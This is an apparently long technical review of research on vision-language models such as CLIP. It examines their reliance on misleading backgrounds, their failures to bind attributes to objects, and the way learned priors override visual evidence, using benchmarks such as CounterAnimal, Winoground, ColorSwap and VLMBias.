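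The selection also favours CLIP, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four ImageNet classifiers had wrongly named the missing object. However, every CLIP model they tested had an output layer for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which may have brought back some shortcuts. The score of the ConvNeXt-L trained on ImageNet-21k fell from 0.943 to 0.910 after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues saw a related effect when they fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features on ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly.

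CLIP-trained networks probably still use some of the same cues. Neuhaus and colleagues' correction, SpuFix, finds the direction in another network's features that best matches each spurious pattern and removes that direction's positive contribution to the class score. SpuFix raised the AUC of a ResNet-101 from 0.748 to 0.795, but raised the CLIP-trained ViT-L/14's AUC only from 0.912 to 0.914. Either the CLIP model relies less on these patterns, or the matched directions capture them less well.

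### Is the advantage due to the training data?

Fang and colleagues found that captions added no robustness when the images stayed the same, which suggests that CLIP's advantage comes from the choice of images. Their experiment does not show what is special about those images. The web data may contain pictures much like the test pictures. For example, CLIP may do well on sketches because it has seen many sketches.

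Wang and colleagues, who made the CounterAnimal photographs, argue that this overlap makes the standard comparisons misleading. They cite *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2023) as evidence, but its main result counts against their argument. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the training images most similar to the test sets, until the remaining web data was no closer to them than ImageNet's training set is. CLIP models trained on the reduced data did worse on some test sets, but their overall performance stayed high, so close matches explain only part of CLIP's advantage.

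Neither experiment measures shortcut reliance. A model can learn from varied web images to recognise a sketched polar bear and still rely too much on snow when classifying a photograph. On ImageNet-X, for example, CLIP had an advantage in effective robustness for unusual colours and textures but not for unusual backgrounds.

### CounterAnimal

For CounterAnimal, Wang and colleagues reversed the usual approach by looking for backgrounds that mislead CLIP. They downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations. They discarded mislabelled and unclear pictures, including any where the animal was mostly hidden or did not fill most of the frame, and manually labelled the backgrounds of the rest, using categories such as water, snow, sky, tree and human (usually a hand holding the animal).

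Next, they ran a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, a web collection of 400 million image-text pairs, and had it choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they labelled photographs with the highest-accuracy background "easy" and those with the lowest-accuracy background "hard". The final set has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees, and 56.9% of dung beetles on earth but 17.0% of those on a hand.

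The table groups CLIP models with ImageNet classifiers that have similar easy accuracy, which avoids some of the problems with comparing raw accuracy drops. DFN-2B is a web collection filtered by a network trained to pick out good image-text pairs, and VGG-11 is an old convolutional network.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.11% | 52.17% | 20.94 |
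| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's web data | 73.08% | 56.56% | 16.52 |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.37% | 56.12% | 17.25 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.03% | 70.61% | 14.42 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 84.97% | 74.98% | 9.99 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.12% | 81.47% | 7.65 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to the spurious features in CounterAnimal. Most of these comparisons support this, and the one between the two ViT-B/16 models with an easy accuracy of 85% is especially informative because they have the same architecture. But there are clear exceptions. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 does about as well as VGG-11, and a large CLIP model trained on five billion filtered pairs has the smallest drop of all, 6.56 points.

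Larger CLIP models seem to handle hard backgrounds better, but much of the improvement comes from higher accuracy on all the photographs. For models trained on LAION-2B, the drop in accuracy is 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and 10.6 for the much larger ViT-bigG/14. The hard background divides the smaller model's odds of a correct answer by about 2.4 and the larger model's by about 2.1, so the background's effect shrinks much less than the raw drop does. On COVAR's new backgrounds, larger models were also more accurate but did not make fewer background-driven errors.

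More data made little difference. With ViT-B/16, the drop was 20.9 points after training on LAION-400M and 20.0 after LAION-2B. Better-filtered data made a larger difference. ViT-L/14 lost 9.4 points when trained on DataComp-1B and 16.0 when trained on LAION-2B, though part of this gap again comes from higher overall accuracy.

### How the choice of photographs affects the result

Choosing the backgrounds on which one model scores best and worst produces a gap even if backgrounds have no effect. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 70% on two backgrounds, with 150 photographs of each, close to the average in CounterAnimal. Its measured accuracies would differ by more than 5 points for about a third of animals by chance. The many gaps above 20 points are too large to be due to chance, but some of the smaller ones may be. The model used to choose the backgrounds recognised 84% of beavers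 in water and 67% of those on grass, while the LAION-400M ViT-B/16 did better on grass (85% against 76%).

This kind of error also affects the comparison between model families. A photograph that happens to be hard for one CLIP model is probably harder for other CLIP models than for an ImageNet classifier, even if the background is not the reason.

The results also depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues used "A photo of" followed by the animal's name. When they instead averaged the text embeddings of 80 prompts, as OpenAI had done, the drop for the model used to select the photographs fell from 30.2 points to 23.5. The DFN-2B model in the table then scored 85.2% on the easy photographs and 74.3% on the hard ones, where it was less than a point behind the ImageNet ViT-B/16. The DataComp ViT-L/14 nearly matched ConvNeXt-L on the hard photographs, with 81.2% against 81.5%. Wang and colleagues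 still find that ImageNet models generally have smaller drops, but changing the prompt evidently removes much of their lead in some comparisons.

The most useful check is in an appendix, where Wang and colleagues repeated the selection with an ImageNet ResNet-50 instead of CLIP. For each selection, the table shows accuracy on the easy group, then the hard group.

| Model | Groups selected with CLIP | Groups selected with ResNet-50 |
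|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 73.1% → 52.2% | 73.7% → 53.2% |
| VGG-11 | 73.4% → 56.1% | 73.8% → 46.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, DFN-2B | 85.0% → 70.6% | 83.4% → 68.8% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.0% → 75.0% | 85.1% → 66.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3% → 79.9% | 88.9% → 77.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1% → 81.5% | 89.9% → 77.2% |

The result now reverses, with VGG-11 losing 27 points and the LAION-400M CLIP model losing 20. The other two ImageNet classifiers also lose more than their matched CLIP models. Averaged over the two selections, the losses are similar: 20.7 points for the LAION-400M model and 22.2 for VGG-11, 14.5 and 14.2 for the second pair, and 10.6 and 10.2 for the third. This average is only a rough correction, because the two selections may not be equally severe, but it gives no sign that web training made models less sensitive to animal backgrounds overall.

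Wang and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that the two kinds of model learn different spurious features. This is probably partly true, but the features overlap a lot. The first two CLIP models in the table lose about as much accuracy on the backgrounds selected against ResNet-50 as on those selected against CLIP, so they are still misled by cues that mislead an ImageNet classifier. Wang and colleagues also list the backgrounds for nine animals under both selections. CLIP and ResNet-50 did best on the same background for eight of the nine, such as rock for agama lizards, but did worst on the same background for only two, vultures and iguanas. Both kinds of model seem to benefit from the animal's usual setting and to differ more in which unusual settings hurt them.

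### Are the backgrounds really to blame?

In both selections, the easy and hard groups contain different photographs, so something other than the background may cause the drop. To connect the gaps to training data, Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a still larger web collection, for 44 of the animals and counted the backgrounds among the 100 most relevant images for each. The easy background was more common for 36 of the animals. For polar bears, they counted 17 images with snow and one with grass. This is consistent with the idea that CLIP learned which backgrounds go with which animals.

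Two exceptions suggest another cause. Arctic foxes and ptarmigans (a kind of grouse) appeared on grass slightly more often than on snow, yet the selecting model's accuracy was 41 points lower on grass than on snow for the foxes and 29 points lower for the ptarmigans. Both animals are white in winter and mostly brown or grey in summer, so they often look different in the photographs on grass. A model that ignored the background completely could still do worse on those photographs. Likewise, a flamingo photographed against the sky is often flying, so its pose differs from that of one standing in water.

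*Concept Regions Matter* used its heat maps, which show the image regions behind each answer, to estimate how much of the drop comes from backgrounds. A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The paper attributes 6.23% in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group to the background. These must be percentages of the errors, not of all photographs, because the figure for confusion between similar species, 60.4%, exceeds the total error rate in either group.

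The share of errors driven by the background looks almost constant, but the hard group has more errors. Multiplying this share by the error rate gives about 2.0 background-driven errors per 100 easy photographs and 3.4 per 100 hard ones. The increase of 1.4 points accounts for about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap in accuracy.

That is probably too low because, as on COVAR, the heat maps miss errors that happen only because the usual background is gone. But OCCAM hardly changed the gaps of two CLIP models, even though it separates the animal from its surroundings in both groups and so should remove that effect.

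Differences in training also complicate the comparison with ImageNet classifiers. Those classifiers had about 1,200 labelled training photographs of each animal, often in several poses and settings, whereas CLIP had to match the animal to its name. The selecting model recognised only 18% of minks even on their easy background. Models with the same average accuracy on easy backgrounds can still differ in how well they recognise a particular species.

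### The theorem and its assumptions

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect CLIP to use backgrounds. In their model, one number for the animal and one for the background determine both an image and its caption. The animal's number has an average of $y$, which is $1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The background's number has a standard deviation of $\sigma_b$ and an average of $\mu$ or $-\mu$, whose sign matches that of $y$ with probability $p$. Two linear encoders learn from these image-caption pairs with a simplified contrastive loss.

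The theorem makes three main assumptions about this data. The background almost always goes with the class ($p$ is close to 1). It varies less around its average than the animal does ($\sigma_b<\sigma$). It is also strong, with $\mu \geq (\sigma^2+2)/2$, which makes its average larger than the animal's. If the encoders also have enough dimensions for the number of training pairs, the error on images with the wrong background is, up to a vanishing term, at least

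$$1-\Phi(\kappa), \qquad \kappa=\frac{\sigma^2+2-2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)^2\sigma^2+(2\mu p-1)^2\sigma_b^2}}$$

where $\Phi(\kappa)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $\kappa$. As an invented example, let $\sigma=1$ and let $p$ be practically 1. The background must then have a strength of at least 1.5. At exactly 1.5, $\kappa$ is zero and the error is at least 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. If the strength is 2 and $\sigma_b$ is 0.5, $\kappa$ is −0.4 and the error is at least 66%, so the background usually decides the answer.

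Much of this follows from how the theorem models text. It treats the prompt for a class as the average caption of that class, so the prompt for "polar bear" implicitly contains snow. This is plausibly what CLIP learns from real captions, but the proof assumes it.

The theorem does not cover classifiers trained on labels. Such a classifier would presumably also use the background if it is strong and nearly always matches the class. The theorem therefore shows that contrastive training can fail under these conditions, but not whether it does better or worse than training on labels.

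### ColoredCOCO and coloured digits

To compare the two kinds of training, Wang and colleagues built ColoredCOCO, which has nine classes of everyday objects on coloured backgrounds. In the training set, 80% of the pictures in each class have the background colour assigned to that class. In the shifted test set, objects appear on colours assigned to other classes during training. They fine-tuned two OpenAI CLIP models in three ways: contrastively with captions that name only the object, contrastively with captions that also name the background colour, and as ordinary classifiers with labels.

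| Training on ColoredCOCO | ResNet-50, usual → shifted colours | ViT-B/16, usual → shifted colours |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 69.7% → 68.3% | 73.1% → 71.2% |
| Captions with the object | 95.7% → 0.8% | 97.9% → 21.0% |
| Captions with object and colour | 94.1% → 0.2% | 97.1% → 1.7% |
| Labels | 94.4% → 5.3% | 94.8% → 1.3% |

Guessing among nine classes would give about 11% accuracy. Most of the fine-tuned models scored far below that on shifted colours, so they were probably naming the class that had appeared with that colour in training. Contrastive training did not prevent this, and naming the colour in the caption did not help. This is evidence against a strong form of Xue and colleagues' claim that detailed captions teach a model to separate objects from their usual surroundings.

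The zero-shot models, however, lost less than 2 points, so CLIP hardly relied on the background colour before fine-tuning. It learned the shortcut from a small set of pictures made to contain it. Wang and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the best accuracy on the usual colours, where a model that uses the shortcut does well. The experiment therefore shows that the contrastive loss doesn't protect a model from a strong shortcut in its fine-tuning data, but not whether training on hundreds of millions of varied web images would.

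Wang and colleagues used coloured digits to rule out the possibility that CLIP's text encoder had failed to understand the captions. They replaced each caption with an exact code for the digit and the colour. In one version with two classes, the digit and the colour each matched the label in 90% of the training pictures. When they reversed the usual colours, contrastive training gave an accuracy of 50.08% and ordinary training 50.13%. Results were similar in most other versions.

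The close match is less surprising given how they implemented the contrastive version. They argue that, with exact codes, matching images to captions amounts to classifying the digit and the colour separately, so they added a second output for the colour. The network never had to match a picture of a digit to its own caption rather than another picture's. Xue and colleagues' explanation for CLIP's advantage depends on that kind of comparison, so the digit experiment doesn't test it.

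### Generative VLMs on the same photographs

Wang and colleagues also tested two generative VLMs from 2023, giving them 20 candidate names for each animal to save computing time. LLaVA 1.5 scored 40.1% on the easy photographs and 30.1% on the hard ones, and MiniGPT-4 scored 48.0% and 39.7%. Their accuracy fell by 10.0 and 8.3 points, less than that of most CLIP models.

The table that compares them with CLIP lists CLIP scores from the wrong test, the one with 1,000 candidates instead of 20. The correct scores, given in an appendix, differ only slightly. With 20 candidates, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 86.4% on the easy photographs and 72.1% on the hard ones, a drop of 14.3 points instead of the 15.1 in the main table.

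The scoring method is a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues asked what the main object was and measured how likely the language model was to produce each name as an answer. That likelihood depends partly on how common the words are, regardless of the picture. LLaVA 1.5 uses an OpenAI CLIP encoder, so its 40% accuracy on the easy photographs probably reflects the scoring more than what the encoder detected. If word frequency determines many of the answers, changing the background can't affect them much, and accuracy will drop only slightly even for a model that relies on backgrounds. Asking a yes-or-no question for each name, such as "Is there a flamingo in the image?", worked even worse, because both models often answered yes for animals that weren't there.

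## Matching attributes to the right object

One picture shows a red cube and a blue ball, and another shows a blue cube and a red ball. Both contain the same shapes and colours, so to match each picture with its caption, a model must assign each colour to the right object. Researchers call this binding. Unlike a picture of a polar bear on grass, which tests whether a model relies on a misleading cue, these pictures contain no misleading cues.

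### Why the right words are not enough

Suppose a model treats a caption as a bag of words, meaning that it adds up what each word contributes and ignores the order. Leaving out the small words, its embedding of "a red cube and a blue ball" is

$$t = w_{\text{red}}+w_{\text{cube}}+w_{\text{blue}}+w_{\text{ball}}$$

"A blue cube and a red ball" gives the same sum, so each picture is equally similar to both captions. In the notation of the two-image scores, $s_{11}=s_{12}$ and $s_{21}=s_{22}$. The model fails the text score because the captions tie. It also fails the image score, which requires $s_{11}>s_{21}$ and $s_{22}>s_{12}$. These equalities turn the second condition into $s_{21}>s_{11}$, which contradicts the first.

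Real models respond at least slightly to word order, which breaks the ties. In an invented example, picture 1 scores about 0.30 with both captions and picture 2 about 0.27, with random differences of around 0.005. The model then chooses between captions at random, so it picks the right caption for both pictures a quarter of the time. But picture 1 scores higher than picture 2 with both captions almost every time, so the image score is close to zero. A model that is nearly a bag of words should therefore have a text score of about 25% and a much lower image score.

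### Winoground and ColorSwap

Winoground contains 400 examples, each with two photographs and two captions, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Four experts wrote the captions and found the photographs in the Getty Images library. Thrush and colleagues had at least ten crowd workers judge each of the 1,600 combinations of image and caption, and used the share who said "match" as the similarity. The human group score, the share of examples with every comparison right, was 85.5%. The workers saw only one image and one caption at a time, and Thrush and colleagues expect that people would do substantially better if they saw both images and both captions together.

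CLIP's text score was 30.8% and its image score was 10.5%, close to the pattern of the invented example. When both photographs came from the same series, often with the same people and background, its image score was zero. But CLIP isn't just a bag of words. On 26 examples whose swaps often change a word's form or part of speech, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", its text score was 81%, slightly above the human score of 77%.

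*ColorSwap* (Burapacheep, Gaur and colleagues, 2024) limited the task to colours. It has 1,000 examples, 300 of them for testing, with captions such as "someone holding a yellow umbrella wearing a white dress". Image generators made the pictures, but they often mixed up the colours and could draw the right picture from the wrong caption. Annotators therefore looked at pictures generated from both captions and chose the ones that fitted. The paper reports no human score, but people would presumably do very well, since people chose every picture.

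The table gives group scores. BLIP, a model from 2022, appears twice because it can either compare separate embeddings of the image and caption, as CLIP does, or process the two together.

| Model | Winoground | ColorSwap |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 85.5% | – |
| Random similarity scores | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 10.3% | 30.3% |
| SigLIP 2 Giant (2025) | 13.3% | – |
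| BLIP, separate embeddings | 12.8% | 51.0% |
| BLIP, image and caption together | 20.3% | 87.3% |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | – | 42.0% |
| GPT-4V | – | 72.0% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 69.8% | 91.1% |

CLIP recognises what is in ColorSwap's generated pictures, but it often fails when the wrong caption contains the same words as the right one. When Burapacheep and colleagues replaced each example's colour-swapped partner with a random example from the same set, CLIP's group score rose to 99.7%.

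BLIP's two ColorSwap scores suggest that comparing separate embeddings of the picture and the caption is part of the problem. When BLIP processes the two together, individual words can interact with individual parts of the picture. Joint processing doesn't always help, though. Flava, which also has both options, scored 15.7% with separate embeddings and 10.3% with joint processing.

Newer contrastive models have improved little on Winoground. The SigLIP 2 score comes from *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025), whose inference-time method raised it only to 14.8%. GPT-4.1 does far better, according to scores from Zhu and colleagues, who proposed the looser matching condition. With a method based on that condition, GPT-4.1 reached 91.4% on Winoground and 97.4% on ColorSwap. They describe the Winoground score as better than human performance,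 but the human score of 85.5% used the strict condition and the workers never saw the alternatives, so the comparison favours the model.

GPT-4.1's lower score on Winoground may not be due to binding errors. Some Winoground captions depend on idioms or on subtle preferences about what a phrase refers to, and people's group score was only 41% on the examples that Thrush and colleagues tagged for this. ColorSwap is therefore the better measure of binding.

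### VisMin and smaller changes to the image

The two pictures in a Winoground or ColorSwap example can differ in more than the swap, for instance by showing different people or the same umbrella from another angle. *VisMin* (2024) changes as little of the image as possible, in complex, natural-looking scenes. Its 2,084 test samples change an object (579), an attribute (294), the number of objects (589) or a relation between objects (622). People checked all the images and captions.

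A test of binding must change the image only slightly and use the same words in both captions, as when two objects swap colours or places. If one ball turns from red to blue and the caption changes from "a red ball" to "a blue ball", a bag-of-words model can pass by detecting blue. Simple rendered scenes can meet both requirements.

### A loss that seldom needs word order

Researchers disagree about why CLIP fails to match attributes to the right objects. One explanation is that its training hardly ever required it to. CLIP learned to match images with their captions in batches of about 32,000 pairs. For a photograph of an orange cat and a brown dog, the words "cat" and "dog" are usually enough to pick the right caption, because the others are about things like cars, cakes and shoes. Word order would matter only if the batch also contained a caption like "a brown cat and an orange dog", which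 is very unlikely in a random selection from the web.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, shuffled captions to test whether word order matters for this kind of matching. With the original captions of MS-COCO's test photographs, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of the pictures. This fell to 42.0% when they shuffled only the nouns and adjectives, which can turn "a blue ball and a green chair" into "a green ball and a blue chair", and to 34.1% when they shuffled all the words. BLIP's corresponding figures were 81.4%, 71.0% and 69.0%.

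When all the words were out of order, CLIP lost about a third of its correct answers, which seems too many to call marginal, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues do. Some of this drop may have occurred because shuffled text looks unlike most of CLIP's training captions. Still, a model that ignores word order can do most of the matching, so training only weakly encourages it to learn binding.

The shuffling test shows how little a model can learn and still score well, but it doesn't show what CLIP learned. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested that with ARO, which has over 50,000 cases. In the 28,748 cases about attributes, a model sees one photograph and chooses between captions such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". Because each case has only one image, a language model can often choose the right caption without seeing it. CLIP was right 62% of the time,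 when guessing would give 50%. BLIP was right 88% of the time, although its training also included a contrastive loss, so that loss allows a bag-of-words solution but doesn't require one.

Experiments that changed CLIP's training also support this explanation. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned with swapped captions as hard negatives (wrong captions that differ slightly but meaningfully from the right one), scored 71% on the attribute cases. Training CLIP on 1,400 ColorSwap pairs raised its ColorSwap group score from 11.7% to 63.0%, though its Winoground score stayed below 10%.

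### Information lost in the caption's embedding

A second explanation is that the fault lies in the text encoder, which must compress a whole caption into one vector. If the vector no longer records which animal was orange, the model can't recover that information from an image. In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) tested this without images by training T5, a language model, to reconstruct captions from their vectors. They counted a reconstruction as correct only if it matched the caption word for word.

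With CLIP ViT-L/14, 81.8% of captions like "an orange cat" were reconstructed correctly, but only 23.6% of captions like "an orange cat and a brown dog" were. Many errors attached a description to the wrong noun. A single vector can in principle hold this much information. When Kamath and colleagues trained another encoder specifically for reconstruction, T5 recovered 92.9% of all the captions, compared with 28.5% for CLIP ViT-L/14. But CLIP isn't the only encoder with this difficulty, since only 32.8% of the captions with two coloured animals were recovered from SBERT, a sentence encoder trained on text alone.

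A reconstruction can fail even when the vector contains the information, because T5 may replace an odd caption with a more likely one or may not have learned to decode that part of the vector. Kamath and colleagues therefore checked whether CLIP also fails to match images to the captions that T5 fails to reconstruct. They collected 600 pairs of photographs whose captions differ in one word, such as "a person before opening an umbrella" and "a person after opening an umbrella". CLIP failed the image score on 96% of the pairs where T5 got at least one caption wrong, and on 59% of the pairs where T5 got both right.

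They conclude that good text embeddings are necessary but not sufficient. Their figures also suggest that roughly three-quarters of CLIP's failures happened on pairs for which the text embeddings had kept the necessary information. This estimate assumes that the six kinds of caption in the set are equally common, in which case CLIP failed the image score on 65% of all pairs. For the failure rates of 96% and 59% to average 65%, T5 must have failed on about 16% of the pairs. However, most of these captions test actions, positions or timing, and none swaps attributes between two objects, so the share could be different for binding.

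### Binding stored differently in the two encoders

Both encoders might also keep the binding but record it in ways that don't match. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, looked for binding in each encoder separately. They captioned rendered scenes, including scenes of simple coloured shapes from CLEVR. With the encoders frozen, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, for each kind of object. For example, the cube's probe was trained to predict the cube's colour from the embedding of the whole scene.

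With two objects and eight possible colours, the probes were right for 96% of CLEVR images and 100% of captions. But when CLIP itself chose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right 56% of the time.

A probe that can detect which two colours are in the scene, but not which object has which, can reach about 50% accuracy, so the 12% expected from guessing among eight colours is too low a baseline. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to report the colours without linking them to objects, and probes on those encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. CLIP's scores of 96% for images and 100% for text are still clearly higher, but the margin is smaller than it is over guessing, particularly for text.

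Koishigarina and colleagues found further evidence on the image side with a search task. They filled scenes with green spheres and red cubes, then added a single red sphere to half of them. Every scene already contained red objects and spheres, so only the combination was new. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings detected the red sphere with over 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, while zero-shot CLIP was at chance.

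They then tried to reconnect the two encoders. They left both frozen and inserted one matrix $A$ between the image embedding $x$ and the text embedding $t$:

$$s = x^{\top}A\,t$$

They trained only this matrix, $A$, using captions with swapped colours as wrong answers. Accuracy at choosing the right caption rose from 58% to 95% on the CLEVR test scenes, and from 50% to 94% on a set of rendered animals. If CLIP gave both captions the same embedding, their scores would still be equal after multiplication by $A$, so the text embeddings must already have differed in a way that the image embeddings could match. With $A$ applied, the cosine similarity between the patterns that the probes used for images and for text rose from 0.20 to 0.75 on CLEVR.

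This is strong evidence for scenes with two simple objects, but the matrix had a smaller effect on photographs. It raised accuracy on ARO's attribute cases from 63% to 69%, close to NegCLIP's 71% but far from the results on rendered scenes. Photographs may contain too much for one embedding to represent. In CLEVR, the probes' accuracy on images fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

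The three explanations are compatible. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that the encoders are mismatched because the contrastive loss never trained them to represent binding in the same way. For two coloured shapes, this mismatch seems to be the main problem. The text encoder may also lose information from longer captions, and the image encoder from crowded pictures.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues regard ignoring word order as a shortcut. If they are right, the shortcut comes from training on web captions. The binding test needs captions, so it can't show whether an ImageNet classifier would do better or worse, but training the same probes on the classifier's features would allow a comparison.

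### Generative VLMs in crowded scenes

A generative VLM's language model can draw on each part of the image rather than only comparing two summary vectors, which may be why GPT-4.1 gets most colour swaps right. Crowded scenes are harder. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Gemini 1.5 model on a task from psychology. In the easy version, the models looked for a red sphere among 4 to 50 green ones, and all of them were always right. In the hard version, half of the other objects were green spheres and half were red cubes. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew.

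People show a similar pattern when they have no time to look at objects one by one. After a glimpse of a green square and a red circle, they sometimes report a red square. But the hard search also requires a model to recognise shapes, while the easy one requires only colour, so some of the errors may have come from confusing small cubes with small spheres.

Campbell and colleagues tested the role of shared features more directly by having the models list every object in a scene. They counted the sets of three objects in which mixing up features could lead a model to report an object that wasn't there. For example, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle might report a yellow X. Errors increased with the number of these sets as well as with the number of objects, as expected if the models have difficulty binding features to objects.

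In a counting task, the same models did well with up to five objects and much worse with six or more. They were most accurate when every object had its own colour and shape, and least accurate when all the objects looked alike. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between objects with the same features. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt asked the models to describe each object before giving a total, and a list of ten identical red circles is easier to miscount.

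GPT-4V did better when it was shown fewer objects at a time. In a puzzle with three pairs of shapes, it named all the features correctly in 85% of trials when the pairs were in one image and in 100% when each pair had its own image. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 100% both ways, so the models differed even in 2024.

Some of these errors probably arise after the image encoder. LLaVA 1.5 did poorly on the search task, even though its encoder is a CLIP model and Koishigarina and colleagues could detect the odd object from CLIP's embeddings with a linear classifier. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) examined the internal representations of generative VLMs and found that the models track objects by position. The models represent an object's position separately from its appearance, and use that position to keep the object's features together. Assouel and colleagues traced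 binding errors directly to failures of this mechanism.

If binding fails because a model processes too many objects at once, a reasoning model that examines one part of the picture at a time should do better. The gain from splitting the puzzle supports this. However, none of these studies tested a reasoning model, and GPT-4.1 doesn't reason at length before it answers. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) still describes a noticeable drop in accuracy for modern models when scenes are cluttered or objects share features, but it cites work from 2023 to 2025 for this. GPT-4.1 had nearly closed the gap for two objects with swapped colours by 2025, but it is unclear whether reasoning models have done so for crowded scenes.

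## Familiar objects with one unusual feature

Some tests change one well-known feature of a familiar thing, such as the number of stripes in the Adidas logo or the colour of a strawberry, and check whether the model's answer matches the picture or the usual version. GPT-4.1 gets about nine in ten of ColorSwap's colour swaps right, but when an animal has one leg too many, it counts the legs correctly only 9.5% of the time. A five-legged dog is difficult because the right answer contradicts what the model learned about dogs in training. The picture isn't crowded, and all the legs belong to the same animal.

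### VLMBias

The VLMBias benchmark of Vo and colleagues has 464 different pictures on seven subjects, each at three resolutions, for a total of 1,392 images. Vo and colleagues asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", whereas many earlier tests of priors put a misleading statement into the question. They called the Nike swooshes "stylized curves" to avoid naming the brand. They tested five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

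All five models answered every question about 66 unedited pictures correctly. On the VLMBias images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, while 75.70% of their answers matched the prior and about 7% were wrong in some other way. Chance explains little of this, since o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated their most common answer about 93% of the time when Vo and colleagues ran them five times.

The table also includes GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues tested later.

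| Subject | Images | What changes | Five models, average accuracy | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 273 | One leg added | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Car and shoe logos | 207 | A stripe, circle or similar element | 6.1% | 15.0% |
| National flags | 120 | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 25.8% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | 144 | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 84.7% |
| Game boards | 84 | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 18.2% |
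| Optical illusions | 396 | The true answer reverses in half of the images | 50.9% | 48.5% |
| Patterned grids | 168 | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 18.2% |

The overall accuracy of 17.05% is the average across the seven subjects, weighted equally, and the illusions raise it. The illusion questions have yes/no answers, and half of the illusion images are the standard versions, for which the well-known answer is correct. The models were right on 78.0% of the standard versions and 23.7% of the altered ones. The average for the other six subjects is 11.4%.

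Vo and colleagues invented the patterned grids, so no model could have memorised them. The number of dots or tally marks in each cell increases towards the centre, except in one cell, and the question is about that cell. The models gave the answer that fit the surrounding pattern 43% of the time. Here the rest of the picture misleads the models, much as a railway track misleads CLIP, so the bias rate on VLMBias reflects some reliance on context as well as on priors.

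In two model families, the larger model gave the prior answer more often. Qwen2.5-VL, an open VLM, did so 52.6% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 67.9% with 72 billion, and its accuracy fell slightly. For the two Pixtral models, the rate rose from 59.0% to 72.3%. Vo and colleagues suggest that a model with more knowledge also has stronger priors. If so, this is another kind of error that comes with web training. The test can't compare these models with ImageNet classifiers, because a classifier that only names objects can't report the number of legs.

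### Too little evidence or too strong a prior

A model that answers "four" for a five-legged dog may have failed to detect the fifth leg, or its prior that dogs have four legs may have outweighed the visual evidence. The perfect score on unedited pictures doesn't show which explanation is correct, because the prior gives the right answer for those pictures.

The two explanations can also both be partly true. Bayes' rule shows how evidence and a prior combine:

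$$\frac{P(5\mid\text{image})}{P(4\mid\text{image})}=\frac{P(\text{image}\mid 5)}{P(\text{image}\mid 4)}\times\frac{P(5)}{P(4)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the evidence in the picture, and the second is the prior. In an invented example, the picture favours five legs by 20 to 1, but the model's prior for dogs favours four by 1,000 to 1. The model will answer "four", at odds of 50 to 1. Clearer evidence or a weaker prior would correct the error. VLMs don't necessarily compute anything like this, but the rule explains why evidence that is sufficient for an unfamiliar object may be too weak for a dog.

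Vo and colleagues used a linear probe, like those used to look for binding in CLIP, to test whether the visual evidence reaches the model. They trained the probe on LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open VLM with a SigLIP encoder, to distinguish four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. They repeated the test with plain pictures of four or five rectangles, where the model has no prior about the number.

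| Where the answer comes from | Animals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the image encoder | 95.26% | 99.42% |
| Probe after the connector | 91.24% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08% | 100.00% |
| The VLM's own answer | 49.71% | 65.52% |

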